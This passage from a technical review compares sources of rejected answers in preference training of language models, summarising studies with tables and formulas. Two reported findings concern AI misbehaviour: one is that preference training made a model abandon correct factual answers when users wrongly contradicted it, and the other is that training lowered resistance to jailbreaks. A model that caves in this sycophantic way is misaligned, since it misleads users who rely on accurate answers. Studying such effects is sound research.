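Suppose GPT-4o opens a fifth of its answers with a phrase that the trained model uses in one answer out of 500. That opening alone adds $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ to the reward, whatever follows it. A refusal that both models give equally often adds nothing. The reward measures how much an answer resembles GPT-4o's writing, and safety affects it only to the extent that the two models differ in safety.

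Wang and colleagues measured how separable the chosen and rejected answers were by training a linear classifier to tell them apart. Its scores for GPT-4o's answers and the model's own barely overlapped, while its scores for the model's own best and worst answers overlapped considerably. Across all models and data sets, attacks succeeded least often when the answers were moderately separable. Wang and colleagues suggest that pairs that are very hard to separate carry too weak a safety signal.

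This evidence for the shortcut is indirect. A classifier could also separate the answers easily because one side is safe and the other isn't, which is the difference the model should learn from training. Wang and colleagues also didn't find the cue. They separately tested three changes to pairs that had led to a 51 percent success rate. The rate was 49 percent when they matched the average length of the two sides, 60 percent when they removed stray formatting, and 53 percent when they kept only pairs in which both answers were equally relevant to the prompt.

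The lack of grading could also explain much of this pattern. All six models had already gone through SFT on safety data, so some of their answers were probably proper refusals, and the three worst recipes, which didn't grade answers, trained against these as if they were failures. In the other three, a person or a reward model had judged the rejected answer to be worse. Wang and colleagues also describe a variant in which a reward model chooses between the stronger model's answer and the trained model's own. That variant would have helped separate the two explanations, but their table of safety results doesn't include it.

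An experiment on general abilities gives better evidence that irrelevant differences do harm. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 32,000 prompts, always using its own unchecked answer as the rejected one. In one data set, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answer from scratch. In the other, it made small improvements to Llama's answer, so the two answers in each pair shared far more words. The table shows the change in points at the best checkpoint on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Like SPACE, the APO-zero loss has separate terms for raising the probability of the chosen answer and lowering that of the rejected one.

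| Chosen answer | SFT on the chosen answers | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's own | +2.45 | −5.00 | −1.70 |
| The model's, revised by GPT-4 Turbo | +0.65 | +0.55 | +7.65 |

GPT-4 Turbo's own answers were good enough to imitate, but training the model to prefer them over its own answers made it worse. The revised answers were less useful for imitation but worked much better for preference training. On a second set of questions, DPO with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers again lowered the model's score, by 3.10 points, while DPO with the revised answers raised it by 5.05.

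DPO was not at all close to SFT here. The model had written its rejected answers once, before training, and then trained on them for up to 18 passes, so they were far from the fresh samples that the theorem requires. The rejected answers came from the same model in both data sets, so their source cannot explain why one set of pairs helped and the other hurt. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the harm to DPO learning irrelevant differences along with relevant ones, since two independently written answers differ in many ways that have nothing to do with quality.

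## Pairs sampled from the model against fixed collections

Most experiments that compare sources train one copy of a model on pairs of its own answers and another copy on pairs from a fixed collection. The preferred and rejected answers both differ between the two copies, so these experiments cannot isolate the effect of the rejected answers. They can still help a developer who already has a collection decide whether new pairs are worth sampling and grading.

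### When good answers are improbable

Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh samples help most when the best answers are improbable under the starting model. Their simplest test was a bandit problem, in which a policy picks an answer and receives a reward. Each answer was a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. One reward function peaked at tokens that the starting policy rarely chose, and the other peaked near the tokens it chose most often.

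The policy learned to imitate the best of several samples. With larger batches, it trained for longer on samples from an older version of itself. Smaller, fresher batches sped up learning with both rewards, but stale samples did much more harm when the best answers were improbable. Imitating the best samples involves no negative gradient, so the benefit of fresher samples cannot come from training on the policy's failures.

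The next tests used language models and rewards based on length. In the first, shorter answers earned more, and the starting model almost never gave the ideal answer. Fresher samples helped PPO reach short answers sooner. When the target was the average length in the data, freshness made almost no difference. In a third version, shorter answers again earned more, but 95 percent of the answers in the preference data were artificially shortened, which made them unlike the model's output. Fresher samples helped more in this version.

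Fresher samples also did better in a full-scale test with Pythia-1.4B on everyday instructions, both with REINFORCE and with a method that has no negative gradient. So far, these tests have compared a model's fresh samples only with its stale ones, not with answers from any other author.

Tajwar and colleagues tested something closer to the choice a developer faces by comparing DPO on fixed pairs with DPO on fresh pairs ranked by a reward model. Fresh pairs gave faster learning and better final results on both short-answer tasks, but all methods did about equally well on the average-length task.

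A model can learn to write shorter answers from pairs of its own samples, because almost any batch contains some answers that are a little shorter than others, and the model can approach an improbable length in small steps. The jacket question has no such steps. If the model never writes 100 dollars, all its samples are wrong, and the grader has no correct answer to put in the pair.

Fixed collections can also have an advantage. In Pythia-1.4B, DPO on pairs of the model's own answers lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answers. In Mistral-7B, DPO on UltraFeedback raised the probability of the chosen answers and lowered that of the rejected ones. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback's answers are easier to separate because they come from models of different ability. This explanation is only plausible, because the two runs also used different models, but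 it agrees with Razin and colleagues' finding that very similar answers cause displacement, a fall in the probability of the chosen answer.

### Five explanations for the advantage of fresh pairs

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested why pairs sampled from the model tend to work better than fixed collections. In place of human judgement, they used a preference model with 11 billion parameters to label the pairs in four public collections and later to score the trained models.

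The offline runs trained a policy with 770 million parameters directly on these pairs. The online runs first used the pairs to train a preference model of the same size as the policy, which then graded pairs of fresh samples. Both used IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap $m$ between the two answers instead of an ever larger one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) - m\big)^2\Big]$$

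The online runs generally won more comparisons at the same distance from the starting model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their best results were also higher on all four collections, though the lead was small on two. Better grading can't explain this, because the large model that judged the final results also labelled the offline pairs, while the online runs relied on a smaller substitute.

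One possible explanation is coverage, since an online run sees a wider range of answers. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new copy of the starting model on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, but training on them in random order did little better than the ordinary offline runs. The pairs were the same in both cases, so the difference came from their order. Light shuffling did no harm, which fits Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that slightly stale answers work about as well as fresh ones. With one collection, however, pairs in random order did almost as well as fresh ones. It came from Chat Arena, a site where people compare chatbots.

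Low-quality answers in the collections might also have limited the offline runs. Tang and colleagues therefore made new pairs from the finished online policy, which wrote much better answers, and had the large model grade them. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly.

The offline policies ranked 60 to 70 percent of the collection's pairs correctly, while the online policies stayed below 50 percent and still wrote better answers. This counts against a third possible explanation, that the offline policies had not learned to tell good answers from bad ones. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy had little to do with the quality of the answers. A policy trained with the offline loss can therefore get better at ranking pairs without writing much better answers.

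Tang and colleagues then replaced IPO with simple imitation of the better answer in each pair. Fresh samples kept their advantage except on Chat Arena, so the negative gradient is not the only source of that advantage. But shuffling the saved pairs no longer did any harm, which suggests that the harm under IPO came mainly from rejected answers appearing at the wrong time, as the squeezing effect would predict. The evidence is indirect, because IPO and imitation differ in other ways and shuffling was shown to be harmless only at the distances from the starting model that imitation reached.

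The last explanation was model size. As policies grew to as many as 11 billion parameters, the gap between fresh and shuffled pairs narrowed considerably on two of three tasks. The gap between fresh pairs and the original collections narrowed more slowly.

After finding no full explanation, Tang and colleagues looked for fixed pairs that would work better. They combined answers from the starting model and from the online policy after 800 and 4,000 steps. Offline training went better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. When the other answer came from the 800-step policy, the starting model probably supplied most of the rejected answers, since it was the weaker of the two. This fits the idea that a model's own failures are useful. However, the mixed pairs did not clearly beat the original collections.

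That may be because the pairs already resembled the starting model's own output. The model had trained on every answer in the collections, both chosen and rejected, before the experiment. The study is therefore better evidence about stale answers than about answers from unfamiliar authors.

### The part played by the reward model

Pairs sampled from the model need a grader, which may add something that the fixed collection lacks. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) trained Pythia models to summarise forum posts, using the same DPO loss and settings for fixed and fresh pairs. The fixed pairs came with human preferences. For the fresh pairs, the starting model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the same human preferences picked the best and the worst.

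The smaller, 1.4-billion-parameter model initially won 26.2 percent of comparisons with human summaries. Training on the collected pairs raised this to 49.7 percent, and training on the model's own pairs raised it to 56.1 percent. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 30.5 percent to 54.9 percent with the collected pairs and to 60.8 percent with its own. The number of training steps was the same, and no one collected new human judgements. But the model's own pairs were the best and worst of 25 summaries, which probably differ more than the two summaries in a typical collected pair, so the two kinds of pairs may have differed in contrast as well as source.

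The paper's preferred explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and training the language model on samples graded by that rule then improves its writing. With DPO on the fixed collection, the language model has to learn to write better directly from the pairs. If this explanation is right, the benefit of using a model's own pairs comes largely from the reward model that grades them.

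To test this, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tried two tasks on which judging should be about as hard as writing. The first was writing two-word summaries. After DPO on the fixed collection, a further round on pairs sampled from the model raised the win rate only from 21.9 to 23.2 percent, compared with a rise from 49.7 to 59.3 percent on ordinary summaries. In the second task, which scored summaries by their word overlap with a hidden reference summary, the further round took the score from 0.354 to 0.352.

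The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model had also written the summaries in the first set of pairs. The second round replaced the model's older output with newer output, so the distribution-shift explanation would also predict little gain. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), a theoretical analysis, finds that reinforcement learning with a reward model, ordinary DPO and DPO on fresh samples can each perform best, depending on what the reward model and the policy cannot represent.

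### Answers missing from the data

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, used coverage to explain when offline training can fail. They assumed that the starting model had generated the pairs, and asked how much more probable a trained policy could make any answer:

$$\max_{x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; C$$

Global coverage means that, for a single constant $C$, no possible policy gives any answer more than $C$ times the probability that the starting model gives it. Since a policy could put all its probability on one answer, the starting model must give every possible answer a probability of at least $1/C$. Local coverage is weaker because it requires the limit only for policies within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence of the starting model.

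Song and colleagues proved that DPO is guaranteed to find a good policy only if its data has global coverage. To see why, suppose that every pair for the jacket question consists of the answers 100 dollars and 96 dollars, and that the ideal policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Another policy gives them 0.45 and 0.05 and puts the remaining half on 20 dollars. Both policies have the same DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in each pair, and no pair includes 20 dollars.

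The proof assumes, in DPO's favour, that DPO recovers the reward of each covered answer almost exactly, not just the difference between two rewards. Even so, a small error can leave some probability on an answer that the starting model never gives. The divergence from the starting model is then infinite, and so is the penalty in the objective.

A real language model gives every answer some probability, so the penalty stays finite, but $C$ is enormous. If each token of a fifty-token answer has a probability of 10 percent, $C$ has to be at least $10^{50}$. With $\varepsilon$ as the average squared error of the learned reward, the guarantees limit how far each method falls short of the best policy:

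$$\text{DPO: } O\big(C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big) \qquad\qquad \text{Reinforcement learning: } O\big(C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

The local constant is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller. The local constant is enough for reinforcement learning because the reward model's scores are bounded and the penalty for moving away from the starting model applies to the policy's own samples. If the policy began to produce "20 dollars" often, it would appear in those samples and incur the penalty.

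A possible repair, which Song and colleagues call hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), is to run DPO on the fixed pairs and apply the penalty to fresh samples, which don't need to be graded. On forum-post summaries, the win rate rose from 42.2 percent with DPO to 46.4 percent with HyPO for a 1.4-billion-parameter model, and from 44.4 to 50.5 percent for a model twice that size. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 28.4 percent with DPO and 30.7 percent with HyPO.

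The penalty pushes the probability of each sampled answer back toward its starting value, whether the answer is good or bad, so these gains cannot come from learning which samples were failures. Some of the benefit of fresh samples may therefore come from keeping the policy near its starting point, though probably not all of it, since HyPO still did worse than full reinforcement learning.

DPO can sometimes raise the probability of the best answer even if no pair contains it, because the model uses the same parameters to compute the probability of every answer. Song and colleagues constructed an example in which DPO does this while lowering the probability of every answer in the data.

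Coverage is not a reason to prefer a model's own failures to external ones. The fixed pairs in the proof come from the starting model, and they fail because of the responses they leave out. A collection from several stronger models might include good answers that the model being trained would almost never sample.

### When the collection does better

Sun and colleagues also ran a second round of DPO and tested a third model, Phi-2. The external pairs came from UltraFeedback, and the current model produced the other pairs by writing two answers to each prompt. They kept the prompts constant and graded both kinds of pairs with PairRM, a small preference model. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates.

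| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| External pairs | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own pairs | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| External, then external | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| External, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then external | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama-3 always gained more from its own pairs, while Phi-2 always did slightly better with external ones. Zephyr at first gained more from external pairs, as Mistral had in the WPO experiments. After one round on external pairs, a second round on its own pairs raised the win rate by 12.5 points, while a second external round raised it by only 3.0. After a first round on its own pairs, Zephyr still gained more from external pairs.

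Distance from the model's own output cannot explain this pattern. Sun and colleagues checked each model before training and after each kind of first round, and every time the model gave its own answers a higher probability than UltraFeedback's in 84 to 97 percent of comparisons. If closeness to the model's output decided the outcome, training on the model's own pairs would have given better results in every case.

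The results also seem to conflict with those of Tajwar and colleagues, since good answers were presumably improbable under Zephyr and Phi-2, the models that gained most from outside data. The results probably differ because the models had different ways to reach good answers. On the length tasks, the model could improve in small steps and drew new samples throughout training. Zephyr and Phi-2 wrote two answers per prompt at the start of each round, and both may often have been poor. UltraFeedback supplied answers from stronger models that Zephyr and Phi-2 were unlikely to produce themselves.

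### Diversity first, quality later

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model has learned little about the grader's preferences and benefits most from diverse pairs. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the model can already write good answers and benefits most from high-quality pairs. On this account, Llama-3 starts in the second stage, Phi-2 remains in the first, and a round of training on external pairs moves Zephyr from the first to the second.

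To separate the effect of the pairs' source from the effects of their diversity and quality, they trained Zephyr on pairs that Llama-3 had written. The two answers in each pair were as alike as those in Zephyr's own pairs. In the first round, it made practically no difference which model had written the pairs. Zephyr's win rate rose to 13.5 percent with Llama-3's pairs and 13.7 percent with its own, both well below the 20.8 percent with UltraFeedback.

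After an external first round, Zephyr's own pairs now raised the win rate the most, to 33.3 percent, compared with 29.3 percent for Llama-3's pairs and 23.8 percent for UltraFeedback. But Llama-3's pairs produced more than half of the same gain over UltraFeedback, so most of that gain did not depend on Zephyr training on its own answers.

Sun and colleagues use "diversity" to mean the difference in log probability between the two answers in a pair. This measures contrast within pairs, so a collection could score high while covering only a narrow range of answers. UltraFeedback's pairs were also built differently. Each combines the answer that GPT-4 rated best of four with a random one of the other three, whereas the model's own pairs are two samples. UltraFeedback may have helped Zephyr at first because its good and bad answers were further apart in quality.

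### Do the stages predict the results?

Sun and colleagues provide a test of a model's stage that a developer can run before training. If the only sign of the stage were which pairs helped the model more, the stages would merely redescribe the results. For each of 2,000 prompts, PairRM compares two of the model's own answers with two from the collection. The developer then uses the model's own pairs if its answers win more than half of these comparisons, and the collection otherwise. The test takes about 3 percent as much compute as one pass of DPO.

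At the start, the model's answers won 62 percent of comparisons for Llama-3, 40 percent for Zephyr and 23 percent for Phi-2. After an external round, Zephyr's share rose to 66 percent, and the test correctly switched its recommendation to own pairs. (The paper's table of results defines the score as the collection's share, but only the model's own share fits the procedure.)

The test identified the better source in eight of the nine cases in the table above. It was also right in all six cases for two other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, but these were easier because both models were weak and the collection always came out ahead. The test was wrong only for Zephyr after a round of training on its own pairs. Zephyr's answers won 58 percent of comparisons, but external pairs added 8.5 points and its own pairs added 5.5. Sun and colleagues point out that GPT-4 Turbo judged Zephyr's answers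 to be slightly worse than the collection's, but this explanation came after the result and relies on a different grader.

With SLiC-HF, another preference loss, the test was again right in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, it indicated that Llama-3 should train on its own pairs after a round of training on external pairs, but doing so cut the model's win rate from 28.9 to 12.7 percent.

The test is therefore useful, but its success is not strong evidence for two stages. The test amounts to the simpler rule of training on whichever source gives answers the grader prefers. It doesn't measure diversity, which is supposed to matter most in the first stage.

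GPT-4 Turbo preferred Llama-3's answers to UltraFeedback's chosen answers in 59 percent of comparisons, yet UltraFeedback helped Zephyr much more than Llama-3's pairs did in the first round. Something besides answer quality must have mattered. The contrast between the answers in each pair is a reasonable candidate, though the evidence for it comes from one model and one additional source.

None of this shows whether Zephyr's own failures were less useful than UltraFeedback's rejected answers, because UltraFeedback also gave Zephyr better answers to imitate. A run that paired UltraFeedback's chosen answers with Zephyr's own failures could have separated the two effects.

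## Failures written by people and weaker models

Failures are easy to get from a weaker model, because its answers are usually worse than a stronger model's and so don't need to be graded. The strongest case for using them comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak answer to a weaker one, even when imitating the better answer would make the model worse. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two answers.

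The idea came from a test on UltraFeedback. Geng and colleagues removed every answer from a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. Fine-tuning the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the chosen answers in the remaining pairs lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

A toy experiment shows the effect more starkly. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but training it to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, with almost every word a heading. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1. The model learned from these pairs to use more or fewer headings, but not how many to use. Pairs with three headings on each side left the average almost unchanged, at 6.1.

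### Matching data from much stronger models

In the main experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT on about 265,000 preference pairs. One small model wrote all the chosen answers, the next-smaller model in the same family wrote all the rejected ones, and no grader was used. They compared this with training on the original Tulu 3 preference data, for which much larger models wrote many of the answers and GPT-4o graded them. They averaged scores across eleven benchmarks.

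| Model or training data | Average | MATH | GSM8K | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, untrained | 57.5 | 63.1 | 77.7 | 64.0 | 17.8 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT, starting model | 57.2 | 31.2 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 | 39.9 | 79.8 | 72.5 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3B preferred to 1B | 61.1 | 40.9 | 81.5 | 75.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 | 42.6 | 83.4 | 78.6 | 36.1 |
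| Original Tulu 3 data | 63.0 | 42.6 | 84.2 | 80.4 | 32.8 |

Training on answers from the best pair of small models worked as well as training on the original data. Qwen 3B, which wrote the chosen answers, had about the same average score as the starting model but twice its score on MATH, so part of the gain on MATH may come from imitating better mathematics. Imitation is a less likely explanation for the gain on IFEval. Qwen 3B scored seven points below the starting model on that test, yet training on the pairs raised the starting model's score by seven points.

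Model size was also a good substitute for a grader. GPT-4o picked the larger model's answer in 80.5 percent of pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9. The recipe also worked on OLMo-2-7B-SFT. Training on Qwen 3B and 1.5B answers raised its score from 50.0 to 55.0, while OLMo's original preference data raised it to 54.8.

### Preferring its own answers to a smaller model's

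In a controlled test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with no answers better than its own to imitate. For each of 50,000 prompts, the chosen answer was its own and the rejected answer came from a 3B model from the same family. DPO on these pairs raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Fine-tuning on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the chosen and rejected answers swapped lowered it to 63.2.

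The gain from the rejected answers is plausible but small. Scores improved on seven of the eight benchmarks, but IFEval accounted for about half of the net gain, and the score on BigBenchHard, a set of reasoning tasks, fell by 1.3 points.

### How large the difference should be

Geng and colleagues next built 21 data sets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and always treated the larger model's answer as the preferred one. GPT-4o rated each model's answers from 1 to 5. Tulu's average score after training rose with the difference in ratings until the difference reached about 0.55, then levelled off. The original Tulu 3 data fell on the same curve.

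The quality of the chosen answers mattered less than in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. Chosen answers from the 1.5B model, which was much weaker than Tulu, gave smaller gains, but better answers added little once the chosen answers came from a model about as good as Tulu. The two findings are not directly comparable because Geng and colleagues reported results using the best source of rejected answers for each source of chosen answers, whereas the earlier experiment kept the rejected answer fixed.

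Two pairings left Tulu worse than before training. The 72B model wrote the chosen answers in both, and the rejected answers came from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. The chosen and rejected answers both became less likely during training, an instance of likelihood displacement, and Geng and colleagues suspect that Tulu learned to avoid good behaviour. A rejected answer from the 32B model may well be better than anything Tulu would write. But this can't be the whole explanation, because training Tulu to prefer the 32B model's answers to the 14B model's did not make it worse than before training.

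### Two weak teachers can point the right way

To explain how weak answers can improve a stronger model, Geng and colleagues analysed logistic regression, a simple classifier that chooses between two labels. The student has parameters $\theta_0$, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta_0$ and the ideal parameters $\theta^*$. Two teachers, with parameters $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, label random inputs. Training raises the better teacher's label and lowers the worse teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel. The average step is proportional to

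$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

The better teacher points closer to $\theta^*$, so the difference between the two teachers always has a component in the direction of $\theta^*$, however weak both are. The rest of the difference is the teachers' errors, which do most harm if they reinforce the student's own. This rarely happens with many parameters, because randomly drawn errors are then nearly perpendicular to the student's. With more than 2,000 parameters, at least 90 percent of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70 and 60 percent can improve a student that is 80 percent accurate. Training has to stop before the student picks up too many of the teachers' errors.

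This shows that the method can work, but not that it should beat imitation. Under the same assumptions, the difference between these two teachers can raise the student's accuracy to at most about 80.2 percent, while imitating the 70 percent teacher and stopping at the best moment would raise it to about 81.8 percent. The theory therefore does not explain why imitation hurt the language models.

It doesn't favour external failures either. If the rejected labels are the student's own, training against them only shortens $\theta_0$ and changes none of the student's decisions, so the student can again reach 81.8 percent by moving towards the better teacher. The analysis also leaves out the effects that make a failure's probability matter in language models. Its simplified loss gives a step that doesn't depend on the rejected label's probability under the student. And with only two labels, any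 probability the rejected label loses must go to the chosen one, so there is no squeezing towards a third.

The experiments don't test whether it matters which model the failures come from. That would require keeping the 3B model's chosen answers and comparing rejected answers from the 1.5B model with rejected answers from Tulu itself, with the same difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers. Geng and colleagues show that a weaker model's failures can be enough, but not that training on them works better than training on Tulu's own.

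### The recipe in Olmo 3

Olmo 3, an open family of models, used this method at larger scale. For the version that writes out its reasoning, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers to 200,000 prompts and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The developers filtered the chosen answers but not the rejected ones, because they thought errors there might add useful contrast. The training report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives averages over ten benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter development model.

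| Model or training | Average |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, writer of the chosen answers | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, writer of the rejected answers | 35.1 |
| Olmo after SFT | 70.3 |
| More SFT, on the chosen answers | 64.5 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

The chosen answers came from a model much stronger than Olmo, so this doesn't test learning from two weak models. It does reproduce the other half of the hypothesis, since DPO helped where imitation hurt. The report attributes this to Olmo having already imitated better reasoning during SFT. The gains were largest in mathematics and programming, but the IFEval score fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

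Reinforcement learning also worked better after DPO. After 1,000 steps, a model that had only been through SFT averaged 71.9, while one that had also been through DPO averaged 74.1. Training on external failures first and the model's own afterwards worked better than training on its own alone, although the comparison uses single runs and DPO also supplied chosen answers from a stronger model. None of these preference runs used Olmo's own answers as the rejected ones.

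The version without written-out reasoning used 125,000 pairs from the same two Qwen3 models, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from the answers of 23 models, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*). According to *Olmo 3*, the first two kinds brought complementary gains.

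### Unintended lessons from a weaker model

A small model's answers can be better than a large model's in some respects, and preference training against the small model's answers also discourages those strengths. Blank and colleagues told models that their correct answers to factual questions were wrong. Olmo 3 7B gave up its correct answer in 12 percent of cases after SFT and 32 percent after DPO.

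Most of the increase came from the pairs with a single writer on each side. Qwen3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. After training only on pairs written by these two models, Olmo gave in 35 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent when the labels were reversed. The data contained almost no examples of the behaviour. A user corrected a fact in only 11 conversations, and the model did not wrongly back down in any of them.

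Imitating the chosen answers alone produced less than half of the increase, so the rejected answers probably contributed much of it. The small model's answers were worse overall, but it gave in much less often, and training against its answers seems to have made Olmo somewhat more likely to give in.

Geng and colleagues suspected a similar effect on safety. Training Tulu to prefer Qwen 3B's answers to Qwen 1.5B's lowered its average resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 90.1 to 74.7. They point out that Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B. This doesn't explain the Llama result, because Llama 3B is harder to jailbreak than Llama 1B, yet training Tulu to prefer its answers still lowered resistance to 82.0. The original Tulu 3 data lowered it to 79.1, so the shared prompts may be part of the cause.

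### A failed replication

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce the match with graded data in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. The preference data for OLMo2-1B-SFT contains answers from many models, ranked by a judge model. They replaced all the answers with those of a larger and a smaller model from one family. Training on the original data raised the model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the replacements lowered it by 0.1, averaged over several pairs of models. Data from single pairs of models also did worse than the original data when used to train six other models of up to 8 billion parameters.

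Their explanation is that the model learned to recognise who wrote each answer. Suppose the larger model uses bold type in 60 percent of its answers and the smaller one in 10 percent. Guessing from bold type alone would identify the chosen answer 75 percent of the time, and more data from the same two models wouldn't change that rate. On school mathematics problems, formatting alone separated one pair of models perfectly.

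To test this, they drew the answers from nine models, which they ranked by benchmark scores rather than with a judge. Compared with single pairs, this raised the average gain from 0.6 to 1.5 points for Qwen2-1.5B and from 0.8 to 2.0 for Gemma2-2B. It helped a third model slightly and a fourth not at all, and all the results stayed well below those with the original data. Curci and colleagues did not test removing the formatting cues from otherwise identical pairs, so the evidence for their explanation is indirect.

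The conflict between the two studies remains unresolved. Single-pair data matched the original data for OLMo-2-7B-SFT but not for the 1B model from the same family. Curci and colleagues also did not try the Qwen 2.5 pair that had worked best for Geng and colleagues. Success with one pair of weak models therefore does not guarantee that another pair will work.

### Harmful answers labelled by people

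External failures may be most useful for behaviour that people can recognise as bad more easily than they can write a good alternative. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, make this argument about harmful answers. In an existing safety collection, they found that many of the answers people had preferred were harmful too. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D²O), discards the preferred answers and uses the model's own samples in their place:

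$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D}^2\text{O}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \Delta(y_i) - \alpha\,\Delta(y_l)\right)\right]$$

Here $y_l$ is an answer that people labelled as harmful, $y_1$ to $y_K$ are the model's samples, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly training pushes against the harmful answer. The method is almost the reverse of SPIN, which rejects the model's own answers. Averaging over several samples, eleven in the main experiment, limits the damage if one of them is harmful.

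Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, on about 14,000 prompts. Reward models scored the trained model's answers for harmfulness and helpfulness, and GPT-4 compared them with the original model's answers.

| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Wins over original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Alpaca | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
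| DPO on human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| Harmful answers only, without own samples | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| DPO on the D²O data | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |
| D²O, samples drawn without special instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |

D²O reduced harmfulness most, but also made the model somewhat less helpful. Duan and colleagues drew the model's samples using prompts with added instructions, some of them moral. Without these instructions, training on the same harmful answers barely improved the model, as the last row shows. Most of the benefit therefore came from pairing the harmful answers with better-behaved samples.

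Duan and colleagues also conclude that human labels for bad answers are especially valuable, because DPO on the D²O data reduced harmfulness more than DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-3.5. But the two runs also differed in their chosen answers and in the amount of data, 168,000 answers against 28,000. In addition, the people who labelled the answers as harmful may not have written them.

### Other people's reviews

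In personalised writing, a good text by another person can serve as a failure because it is in the wrong style. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-2-7B to write book reviews in the style of particular Amazon users. They used either other users' real reviews or reviews generated by a language model as the failures.

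| Method | ROUGE-1, other users | ROUGE-1, model-written | METEOR, other users | METEOR, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.360 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.314 |
| CoPE | 0.333 | 0.341 | 0.273 | 0.311 |
| DICE | 0.302 | 0.339 | 0.245 | 0.242 |
| UG | 0.377 | 0.383 | 0.339 | 0.301 |
| EG-UG | 0.375 | 0.386 | 0.344 | 0.299 |

The methods below DPO differ in how they select pairs. CoPE and DICE compare an answer's probability under two versions of the model. UG and EG-UG, which Jin and colleagues developed, select pairs in which one answer is much more similar to the user's real review than the other.

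Plain DPO did better on both measures with other users' reviews as negatives, probably because the chosen review was also written by a person, so the model had to learn what distinguished this user from others. With model-written negatives, it could learn just to tell human from machine writing. CoPE did better with model-written negatives, and DICE did clearly better with them only on ROUGE-1. For UG and EG-UG, the better source depended on the measure.

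These differences may be partly due to chance. OPPU, a baseline that uses no negatives, has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.339 in the paper's main results and 0.365 in this comparison. That difference is almost as large as DPO's gain from using other people's reviews.

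## Wrong solutions in mathematics and agent tasks

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, so developers can collect wrong solutions without human labels or a judge model. The same check works for many agent tasks, in which a model takes several steps with tools such as a calculator or a search engine. The check shows which solutions failed but not which step went wrong.

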